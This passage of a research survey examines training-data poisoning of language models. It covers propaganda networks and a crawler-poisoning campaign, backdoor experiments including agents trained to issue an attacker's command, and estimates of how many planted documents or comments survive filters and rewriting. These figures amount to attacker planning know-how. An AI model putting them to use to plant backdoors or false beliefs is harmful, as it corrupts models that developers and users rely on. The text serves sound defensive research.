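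The Pravda network sometimes republishes false stories that first appeared on an innocuous site. In February 2026, the website of Radio Prima, a Belgian local station that mostly covers entertainment, reported that Zelensky had described the front as catastrophic in a call with Belgium's prime minister. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab judged that it probably never took place. Twenty Pravda sites published the story and cited Radio Prima as the source. Training on those pages would expose a model to a Russian talking point that twenty sites attribute to a Belgian broadcaster.

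### Poison Fountain

Site owners can also plant text on their own pages. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks them to serve corrupted text to the crawlers that gather training data. Participants already control a working site, so they don't need to buy a domain or get past a moderator, and the corrupted text inherits the site's reputation. A curator could look for such pages by refetching a sample in an ordinary browser and comparing the text with the crawled version. No published measurement appears to exist of how many owners have joined, how much of the text has passed a developer's filters, or whether it has changed any model.

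### Blocking domains

The simplest defence against the Pravda network is to leave its websites out of training data. NewsGuard doubts that this can work, because the operators keep adding domains, but they have moved most of their sites under one domain, news-pravda.com. Of the 182 addresses the American Sunlight Project counted, 137 were subdomains of news-pravda.com, so a single rule would cover those and any subdomains added later. The project has also published the full list of addresses.

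At least one developer has removed the network's domains from its training data, along with Russian outlets that the EU has banned. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes the resulting model, which covers 34 European languages. The developers regard the bans as a legal obligation and believe they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, since Russian law punishes public opposition to the war and the surviving text is one-sided. They concede that this may have removed forums and other ordinary discussion. They did not train a comparison model without the filters, so the effect on the finished model is unknown.

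Operators can get around a domain blocklist by opening mirrors, which are copies of a site at other addresses. RT registered swentr.site in March 2022, and DFRLab found that people in the EU could still open it in 2026, although many internet providers there block rt.com. The two domains share IP addresses. Common Crawl records the server's IP address for each page, so a curator could search those records for mirrors, as long as the operators keep them on the same servers.

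Blocking the Pravda sites also leaves their sources available to crawlers. State media are a normal part of web data, and a large part in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles and reports that such text makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

Blocklists of propaganda sites also miss the same claims on other sites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) collected search results in nine languages for twenty pro-Kremlin narratives and had people judge whether each of 2,183 pages supported the narrative. A blocklist merged from four public sources caught only 35% of the 388 supporting pages, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. Of the supporting pages it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. The searches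 date from January 2024, before most of the Pravda sites existed, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current list would catch the network itself.

Judging each page by its text worked better. GPT-5.4, the best model Tonneau and colleagues tested, found 69% of the supporting pages, and 73% of the pages it flagged were correct. By those figures, it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the other pages. That is tolerable when 18% of pages support a narrative, as in this sample. If only one page in a thousand did, at the same error rates only about 1% of the flagged pages would support one, although pages on unrelated subjects should be easier to rule out.

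## How much planted text is enough to change a model (2024–2026)

The routes described so far differ in how much text they can deliver. A well-timed edit puts one altered article into a Wikipedia snapshot, while the Pravda network has published millions of articles. Whether a route could change a model depends on how much planted text the change requires and whether that amount grows with the corpus.

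If an attacker needs a fixed share of the final corpus, the number of documents they must plant grows in proportion to the corpus. If they need a fixed number, the same documents are enough in a corpus of any size, even as their share shrinks, and a larger corpus offers more places to plant them. The final mix for Olmo 3 drew on 3.15 billion web documents. At a required share of 0.1%, the attacker would need 3.15 million documents, far more than the 40,000 or so articles that Common Crawl held from the Pravda network's English site. If 250 documents were enough, one person with a single lapsed domain could supply them.

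The amounts in the experiments below all refer to text already in the training data. An attacker would have to publish more, because crawling and filtering remove some of it.

### Poison at 0.1% of pretraining data

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large corpus, then post-train it on more carefully chosen data to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most earlier poisoning experiments on large models tampered with post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, altered only the pretraining data and checked whether clean post-training removed the effect.

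They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. Planted text, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of this, or 100 million tokens. They then post-trained the models on example answers, followed by pairs of better and worse answers.

The researchers tried four kinds of attack. The first aimed to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. After post-training, the poisoned models did so for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger they wrote as fluently as clean models. The second attack made models repeat confidential text from their prompts. Above one billion parameters, the poisoned models leaked more than clean models did in response to a handwritten request for the same text. The third attack, which was meant to make models comply with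 harmful requests, failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent.

The fourth attack used no trigger, so it could affect any user who asked about the subject. The planted text favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. After post-training, the models were still biased towards the planted answers on new questions about the same pairs. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is smaller than California.

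Only the gibberish attack was tried at lower rates. It worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still survived post-training at 0.001% (one million tokens). At 0.0001% it had no clear effect.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could control 0.1% of a training corpus. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the OLMo data, so an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia could control about 0.27% of the corpus. Carlini and colleagues did not expect anyone to edit Wikipedia on that scale, and the attacker would also have to replace the whole text of each altered article.

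The experiment could not separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the two always rose or fell together.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus by giving larger models more clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model read 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each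 corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Planting 250 documents was enough at every model size, while 100 was too few. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly degraded text, and the increase in the poisoned models exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

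Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of planted text by the extra clean text they train on. But when Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text over a fourfold range and kept the model's size the same, it also made little difference.

The earlier results on gibberish fit this threshold, since both place it somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect from 100,000 planted tokens and a lasting one from a million. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and succeeded with 250 (about 420,000).

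The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share for a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the training of a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varying the planted share from 0.1% to 5%. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the success rate.

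Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as corpora grow. The evidence for simple backdoors is strong up to 260 billion tokens, but FineWeb is nearly 58 times that size. They also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and how fast it weakened depended on how they had spread the planted examples through the data.

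*Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which again used a trigger for German answers, found that the backdoor's strength after fine-tuning depended on the amount of clean data as well as the number of poisoned examples. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, even after more than 8,000 steps, and 100,000 alone produced at most 4%. Adding clean data could strengthen the backdoor, but when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it again. No fixed number of poisoned examples therefore works in general, even for backdoors with a similar aim.

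### An agent that issues an attacker's command

A backdoor in an agent could do more harm than one that produces gibberish, because the agent can run commands on a user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb and turned each into an agent that uses the command line. Post-training contained no planted text and had three stages, and the last stage rewarded the agent for completing command-line tasks. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command.

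With planted text at 0.1% of the corpus, the strongest version of the attack gave these results after all post-training:

| Parameters | Prompts with at least one success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues chose 32 tries because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The successes were unevenly spread. If every try by the middle-sized model had the same 10.9% chance, 32 tries would succeed at least once on about 97.5% of prompts, since $1-(1-0.109)^{32} \approx 0.975$. The actual figure was 51.9%, averaged over three training runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

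Post-training did not remove the backdoor. The largest model's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last, while clean models never issued the command. The backdoor also did not show up in standard benchmark scores. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one.

Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of clean and planted text, so the higher success rates come from the models' size. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no models above 4 billion parameters.

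The threshold of 250 documents did not hold for this attack. Hu and colleagues tried 250 in five further runs covering all three model sizes, and the success rate over 32 tries was 0.0% in each. Their documents were about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them held an eighth as much text as the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. But even 2,500 of them, or about 500,000 tokens, had almost no effect. The two smaller models issued the command on at most 0.1% of prompts. The largest did so on 1.4%, in a weaker version of the attack. That version reached 20.0% in a comparable run with the full 0.1% of planted text.

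At the full rate, the corpus contained about 500,000 planted documents. For the strongest version at 4 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues tested only that number and 250, so the number needed for a high success rate could lie anywhere in a very wide range.

Equal numbers of documents also gave unequal results when the corpus grew with the model. In the weaker version, the attack with 50,000 documents succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of this attack varied widely, so these results do not support the idea that the attack needs a fixed share of the corpus either.

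### Changed beliefs and lower quality

A backdoor on a rare trigger has an advantage over other aims because almost nothing else in the corpus contains the trigger, so more clean text adds no examples of the right response to it. True text on the same subject counteracts a false claim, and the amount of that text usually grows with the corpus. For beliefs, the planted share of the text on a subject may therefore matter most, as with Pravda articles on neglected topics, but the pretraining experiments have not tested this.

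Zhang and colleagues tested whether planted text changed a model's beliefs only at a rate of 0.1%. Graf and colleagues have since measured shifts in preference from planted comments at rates as low as 0.001%. Neither result shows whether a few hundred documents could change a belief in a large model.

The best evidence on how many documents are needed comes from fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, which had already finished its normal training. For each claim, they generated up to 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from a plausible story about a golfer to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

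The model usually began to treat a claim as true after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Less plausible claims needed more. The model then often used the claim in related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it. For instance, a model trained on the wrong oven temperature for cakes might use it in code for a smart oven. Training on varied documents, rather than paraphrases of a single description, made the model use the claim in such tasks much more often but made little difference to its direct answers.

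These numbers do not transfer directly to pretraining. Half of the documents in each fine-tuning run supported the false claim, and no further training followed. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others, and post-training would follow. But Slocum and colleagues were mostly trying to overturn facts the model had already learned, whereas a planted text on an obscure subject might contradict little that the model had learned.

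An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies, because they were interested in general damage. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

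$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained.

Halder and colleagues measured values of $a$ that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and training time. In a simple theory, $a$ would be 2. A model that fits clean data as well as possible is at a smooth minimum of the error, where a small step in any direction barely raises it. Corrupted text moves the model by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the error rises with the square of that distance, so a tenth as much corrupted text would add a hundredth as much error. The researchers suggest that rare but informative examples explain the departure from this theory, and they derived similar laws in a simplified model with such data.

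Under a law of this form, damage has no threshold and, for a given model, shrinks steadily as the planted share falls, so a fixed number of bad documents does less damage in a larger corpus. The 250-document result does not show how planted text affects general quality, because the gibberish backdoor leaves answers without the trigger unchanged. It is also not known whether the law holds at shares as small as those in the backdoor studies.

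### Does a trusted source add weight?

All the amounts above give each planted document equal weight. If models learn more from sources that have proved reliable, an attacker who falsely attributes text to one of those sources might need fewer documents.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a random alias and wrote definitions that linked aliases to people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers that the model saw about the alias, while those with the second tag never did.

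The model then trained on new definitions, some with each tag, without any questions to show which were right. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned from the data which one to rely on. The difference was small but consistent. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

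Another test used imperfect tags, with 95% of the definitions under the good tag right and 95% of those under the bad tag wrong. False definitions under the good tag still influenced the model more than true ones under the bad tag. By analogy, a newspaper's thousands of accurate articles could increase the influence of a false one on the same site.

This analogy has limits. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared a reliable source with one that was almost always wrong, and few real sources are that bad. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. The model may therefore have learned mainly to discount the bad source. They could not explain this result, and it reversed when they trained on all the data at once. The effect also weakened as the model processed more examples per training step. The researchers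 used only artificial data and did not test pretraining.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a second study, by Berglund and colleagues (2023), in which models also absorbed more from reliable sources. The 2025 paper explains both results as inference, with the model treating a source's reliability as a hypothesis that accounts for other training data.

A model can make this inference only if it can tell the sources apart. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which examines how well models judge sources, notes that developers usually pretrain on documents without metadata, so models have to distinguish sources mainly by style. For such a model, placing a false article at a newspaper's address doesn't help in itself, although convincingly imitating the newspaper's style might.

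Metadata conditioning, which puts labels such as web addresses before each document, removes this obstacle. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way may learn to prioritise useful sources, or that the labels may merely help it organise the corpus and carry no information about quality. Their experiments measured how efficiently the model learned, not whether a false statement gains influence from a trusted address.

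Models show a clearer preference for credible sources when the prompt names the sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting claims from different sources and found that the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. A preference among sources named in a prompt does not show that the models had learned more from credible sources during training.

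Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing attribution in planted text. They rewrote their false documents to include well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none. This made no difference to how far the model accepted the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

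This is evidence against a large effect from respected names in the text, but the test could have missed a smaller one. Tens of thousands of documents all supported the same claim, so the names may have had little room to strengthen the model's belief in it. A test near the threshold, at a few thousand documents, would be more sensitive. The names also appeared in the body of the documents, whereas the tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues came first and had a record of being right or wrong.

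No published pretraining poisoning experiment appears to have varied the recorded author, date or source of the planted text. Zhang, Souly, Hu and their colleagues varied the amount of poison, the model's size or the attack's aim, and their planted documents carried no source labels that the model could learn to associate with reliability. A direct test would plant the same false statements in several copies of one labelled corpus, changing only the statements' label in each copy. The result would matter in practice because the developers of at least one large released model, Step 3.5 Flash, already put source labels in the training text.

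## Comments and forum posts on other people's sites (2026)

The experiments on how much planted text is enough all began with text already in the training data. Most of the routes described so far for getting it there require an attacker to control a website or edit an encyclopedia. A comment section lets outsiders add text to someone else's page, and a crawler stores the comments along with the article. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would reach a finished corpus.

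The idea comes from online propaganda, in which one operator spreads a message through many automated accounts, but here the posts are meant for crawlers. The attacker is assumed to have the same access to the public web as anyone else and can download the filtering programs that some developers publish. The attacker cannot access the training data and does not know which pages a developer will collect.

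### From comment section to corpus

Graf and colleagues call their method HALFLIFE. It breaks the inclusion probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable}).$$

A page is injectable if an outsider can place text on it. The text is captured if it remains after crawling and text extraction, and it is not filtered if the page then passes the curator's filters.

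For the first factor, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found signs of a comment section on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced real comments in stored copies of the pages with planted ones. Each planted comment contained a question and an answer, which together averaged 37.5 words. They then extracted the text with Resiliparse, the program used for Dolma 3 and DCLM, and found that 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

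The third factor comes from Dolma 3's filters, which accept or reject a page as a whole. Rules on address, length, repetition and unusual symbols let 28.8% of the pages through. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that scores quality. Together that makes 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%.$$

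The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the three factors support the lower figure.

A pass rate of 5.5% is about normal for a web page. Leaving duplicates aside, the document counts in *Olmo 3* imply that roughly 5% of crawled documents reached the final training mix. Pages with their original comments passed slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues report that planted comments made no significant difference, but if they tested all of the roughly 4,400 pages left after extraction, chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 5.5% and 7.2%.

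The quality classifier does not check whether a comment is true. In one test, a planted comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the result scored almost 300 times the threshold for its topic.

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, getting that many planted comments into the corpus would mean going through roughly 190,000 crawled pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, though, and the attacker could skip them. The number of comments to place would be only

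$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300.$$

### Testing the estimate

The 3.4% includes every page with a comment section, whether or not a stranger could post there. In another count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 22.6%, accepted posts from people without an account. Including that share gives

$$0.034 \times 0.226 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0003 = 0.03\%,$$

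and the attacker would have to go through about 820,000 pages. The number of comments to place stays at 6,300, because pages that don't accept a comment only make the search longer. The lower figure may also be too strict, since anyone can open an account on many sites.

The two counts come from different samples. The number of pages with comments, 372,883, is about twice the total number of pages in the sample behind the 3.4%, although, according to the paper, they came from half as many archive files. The researchers must have selected the pages differently, so the 22.6% may not apply exactly to the first sample.

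Moderation is probably a greater obstacle than account requirements, and HALFLIFE does not measure it. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming users or systems. They used their own test copies of WordPress, a common program for running websites, and confirmed that comments there appeared in the page's code and in the extracted text. The owner of a real site may hold comments for approval or delete them as spam, which a stored copy of a page does not show.

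The crawler also has to return to the page after the comment appears and before anyone removes it. HALFLIFE starts from pages that Common Crawl has already collected, so it does not account for the probability that the crawler returns. Both omissions make the estimate too high, and nobody has measured by how much.

All the filtering figures come from one pipeline. FineWeb's curators used a different extractor and different rules, and companies with their own crawlers may use others. The English check alone rejected about 60% of the pages that reached it, so a multilingual corpus could keep more of them. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to be easier to saturate with planted comments, a concern that also arose with lapsed domains and the Pravda network. They add that open corpora are easier to study in advance because their curators publish their sources and tools.

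The figure of 250 documents is hard to apply to comments. Souly and colleagues planted documents averaging about 1,700 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. To match that amount of text, an attacker would have to place more than 200,000 comments to get some 8,400 into the corpus. Nobody has tested whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more for pieces this short. Souly and colleagues also taught their models to produce gibberish, whereas the comments in the HALFLIFE test were fluent English.

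Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach the corpus, so planted comments could make up more than 0.13% of the finished documents. To reach that level, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, which would be about 70 million pages in a crawl the size of August 2026's. Like the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia, the figure is more useful as the odds for a single attempt than as a forecast of how much of a corpus an attacker could alter.

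### Advertisements and machine rewriting

Advertisers can also put text on other people's pages, so Graf and colleagues applied the same method to programmatic advertisements, which automated auctions place on a page while it loads. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Nearly 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl does not run a page's code, so the auction never takes place.

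Some developers use crawlers that do run the code. Graf and colleagues therefore loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser, and most of the slots filled. About three quarters of the advertising units appeared in separate frames whose contents the surrounding page cannot access. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it consisted of stray code and topic links generated by Google, with nothing written by an advertiser.

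This rules out only advertisements that the site's owner does not choose individually. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other paid material that a publisher approves. Such text can reach an archive, as the paid press releases on the Glassbridge sites did.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which is a further obstacle for some planted comments. Graf and colleagues planted each of four kinds of text in 257 to 310 pages that had passed the filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

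| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| An instruction repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Answer 70.0%, trigger 6.7% |
| A claim that one product is better than its rival | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore removed about 99% of the garbled text but left nearly two thirds of the plain claims. Most of the harmful answers also remained, but usually without the trigger, and a backdoor cannot work if its trigger never appears in the training data.

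If a curator rewrote every page, an attacker who needed 250 gibberish comments in the corpus would have to go through more than 15 million pages instead of 190,000. That estimate is generous to the attacker because it assumes gibberish passes the earlier filters as often as fluent text does. An attacker planting a plain claim would need only about one and a half times as many pages as without the rewriting.

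Rewriting can also make a planted claim harder to recognise. Only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and its question-and-answer format. About half of the surviving claims had lost that format and were now part of an encyclopedia-style paragraph.

The researchers also tried rewording comments repeatedly in response to the filters' results, but this did not significantly raise their survival rate. One likely reason is that the filters score the whole page, and a short comment is only a small part of it.

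### What planted comments did to models

To test whether the comments would have any effect, Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in planted text that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then took new statements favouring the promoted company, made a copy of each with the two names swapped, and measured how often a model gave the original a higher probability than the copy. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

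These are the scores of the largest model, averaged over the three pairs of companies:

| Planted share of training text | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

When 0.1% of the pretraining data was planted, the model's preference shifted by 19.0 points. After instruction tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, the shift was 2.6 points. The test used only 20 statements for each pair of companies, so 2.6 points equals one or two statements out of 60 and could be noise. The smallest model kept more of its bias, 7.4 points out of 18.6.

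Zhang and colleagues found that biases of this kind outlasted post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues reused three of the Zhang team's company pairs but got a different result. The reason is unclear, and the two teams used different training data, post-training and amounts of text. If instruction tuning hides the preference without erasing it, the preference might return with further training, but Graf and colleagues did not test this.

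The layout of the comments made little difference before instruction tuning. The results in the table are for planted text labeled as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a curator could easily find and remove. Text without these labels would look most natural under an article and be most likely to escape notice. It shifted the largest model by 18.2 points after pretraining, but its effect disappeared after tuning, when the shift was −0.3.

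The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% share was about 52 million tokens, or roughly a million comments. The researchers produced these by repeating 40 texts for each pair of companies. On the real web, a curator who removes repeated passages might catch some of them.

Even 0.001% would be hard to reach in a large corpus. *Olmo 3* describes pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or 1.2 million comments. At the measured survival rates, an attacker would have to place about 30 million comments for that many to survive, on roughly two in five of the pages with comments in a crawl the size of August 2026's. Fewer might be enough if the number of planted comments matters more than their share. The experiment cannot show whether it does, because the larger models also trained on more planted text. At 0.001%, the shift after pretraining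 grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, while the amount of planted text grew twentyfold.

Olmo 3's developers repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times in training, so any comment on such a page would be repeated with it.

### Forum threads as training data

Forums made up very little of Graf and colleagues' sample. Two common forum programs, phpBB and vBulletin, accounted for less than 1% of the pages with comments, and only about one in twenty of those pages accepted posts without an account. Large forums enter corpora mainly because curators seek them out. Oumi, an open-source training platform, lists Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange among the sources of Dolma 1.7.

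Olmo 3's developers used Reddit in a different form, as multiple-choice questions. They selected subreddits (topic forums) on academic subjects and used GPT-4o-mini to turn posts and their replies into questions. *Olmo 3* reports that these supplied 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens used in midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. In a trial in which such questions made up half the data, the model scored about three points higher on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, than it did when trained on web pages alone.

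Selecting subreddits keeps out most jokes and spam, since a post about celebrities or politics would not qualify. A false but plausible reply in a physics forum could get through, and the rewriting model might turn it into the answer marked correct in a quiz question. The results for paraphrased web pages suggest that plain claims often survive rewriting, but nobody has published a test of whether planted text survives this kind of conversion.

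AI developers can also pay forums for access to their posts. In 2024, 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* described Google's deal with Reddit after a user's joke about adding glue to pizza sauce turned up in Google's AI search answers. Under a deal like this, a developer doesn't have to wait for a public crawler to find a post. The glue answer came from search, so it doesn't show what any model learned in training.

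### What Reddit removes

Reddit's moderation removes some planted posts before anyone can copy them. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that the company's automated systems catch roughly 25,000 posts and comments a day, block 23 million views of spam and revoke close to two million false votes. Votes can affect training data too, because curators have used them to choose text, as OpenAI did for GPT-2.

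Reddit users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, an announcement by ailewu from Reddit's safety team. That is about 12 million a day, so the automated systems catch about 0.2% of them. Volunteer moderators and staff remove more. The 0.2% figure also doesn't show how much spam remains, because nobody knows how much was posted.

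Reddit says users saw 20% less spam in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. That figure covers only spam that users saw, and a crawler or bulk download may also collect posts that almost nobody reads. As with Wikipedia snapshots, a copy made before a moderator removes a post still contains it.

In April 2026, Reddit introduced labels for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, as PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports. A curator could use the labels to leave out these bots, but a spammer has no reason to ask for one. Reddit also lets users hide their posting history, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an account is genuine.

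### The false story of Donald Trump's death

The best-known case of deliberate seeding on Reddit, which involved no spam, is the subreddit r/poisonai (r/poison in some reports). It started in January 2026, and its members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reports 45,000 members and gives examples of their posts, such as a supposed ruling by American food regulators that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. A favourite story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies.

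In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written summary that falsely said President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes one of the posts behind the story, which claimed that Vance had infected Trump after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised that the bite would give him superpowers. According to the post, Kennedy based this promise on an article he had written in red crayon at the age of 14.

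The summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). It did not cite Reddit. The WKNA49 article retold the joke as a news report. As quoted by Tom's Guide, it attributed the story to sources familiar with the situation and changed the crayon article to literature that Kennedy had produced in his youth. Like paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia, the retelling kept the claim but removed the signs that it was a joke. Tom's Guide took WKNA49 for an official news channel.

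Several accounts describe the episode as training-data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the story to poisoned training data. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the information.

The evidence suggests that the false answer came from live search rather than from training data. DuckDuckGo says on its help page that the feature, Search Assist, looks for relevant web pages, writes a short answer from them and links to one or two as sources. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reports that the company relies on models from other developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. His article appeared on 25 June, less than three weeks after the invented death, leaving those developers hardly any time to release a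 model trained on the story. DuckDuckGo said that somebody had deliberately tricked Search Assist. It also corrected the result, which it could not have done so easily if another company's model had learned the false claim in training.

The case does show how little text can mislead a search summary when no reliable page addresses the question. 404 Media's *AI Search* describes research with a similar result, in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit were enough to make AI agents produce spam fairly consistently. A search summary may rest on only one or two pages, whereas in training data the false story appears among many accurate reports about a living president.

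Members of the wider movement do want to affect training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes its goal as feeding bad information to future systems until they become less useful. No published test appears to show that a model learned one of r/poisonai's stories in training. A curator can exclude the subreddit with a single rule, and Olmo 3's selection of academic subreddits would probably have left it out anyway. Copies such as the one on WKNA49 are harder to find because they no longer carry the subreddit's name.

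Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the content was clearly satire and therefore not generally misleading under the company's rules. The rule makes sense for human readers, who can see the subreddit's name and the other jokes around a post, but much of that context may be lost when a program copies a single post into a corpus.

### Keeping comments out of a corpus

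Graf and colleagues suggest several defences but did not test them. The most direct is comment-aware extraction, which recognises comment sections and either drops them or filters them separately from the article. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments in their larger sample, so rules for WordPress alone would cover most of these pages. Filtering comments separately would preserve more genuine discussion than dropping them, but a fluent false claim could still pass a filter, as the comment about Australian gravity did.

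Dropping all comments would block this route wherever the extractor recognises the comment section. It would also remove useful replies, including those that correct mistakes in the article. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much this would affect a model's performance. The method cannot protect forum data, because forum threads consist entirely of text from users.

A curator could also flag or down-weight pages that accept comments without an account. By the paper's figures, such pages make up only about 0.8% of a crawl, so dropping them all would remove little text. But this would discard sound articles along with the comments, and it would not filter out comments by registered users on other pages.

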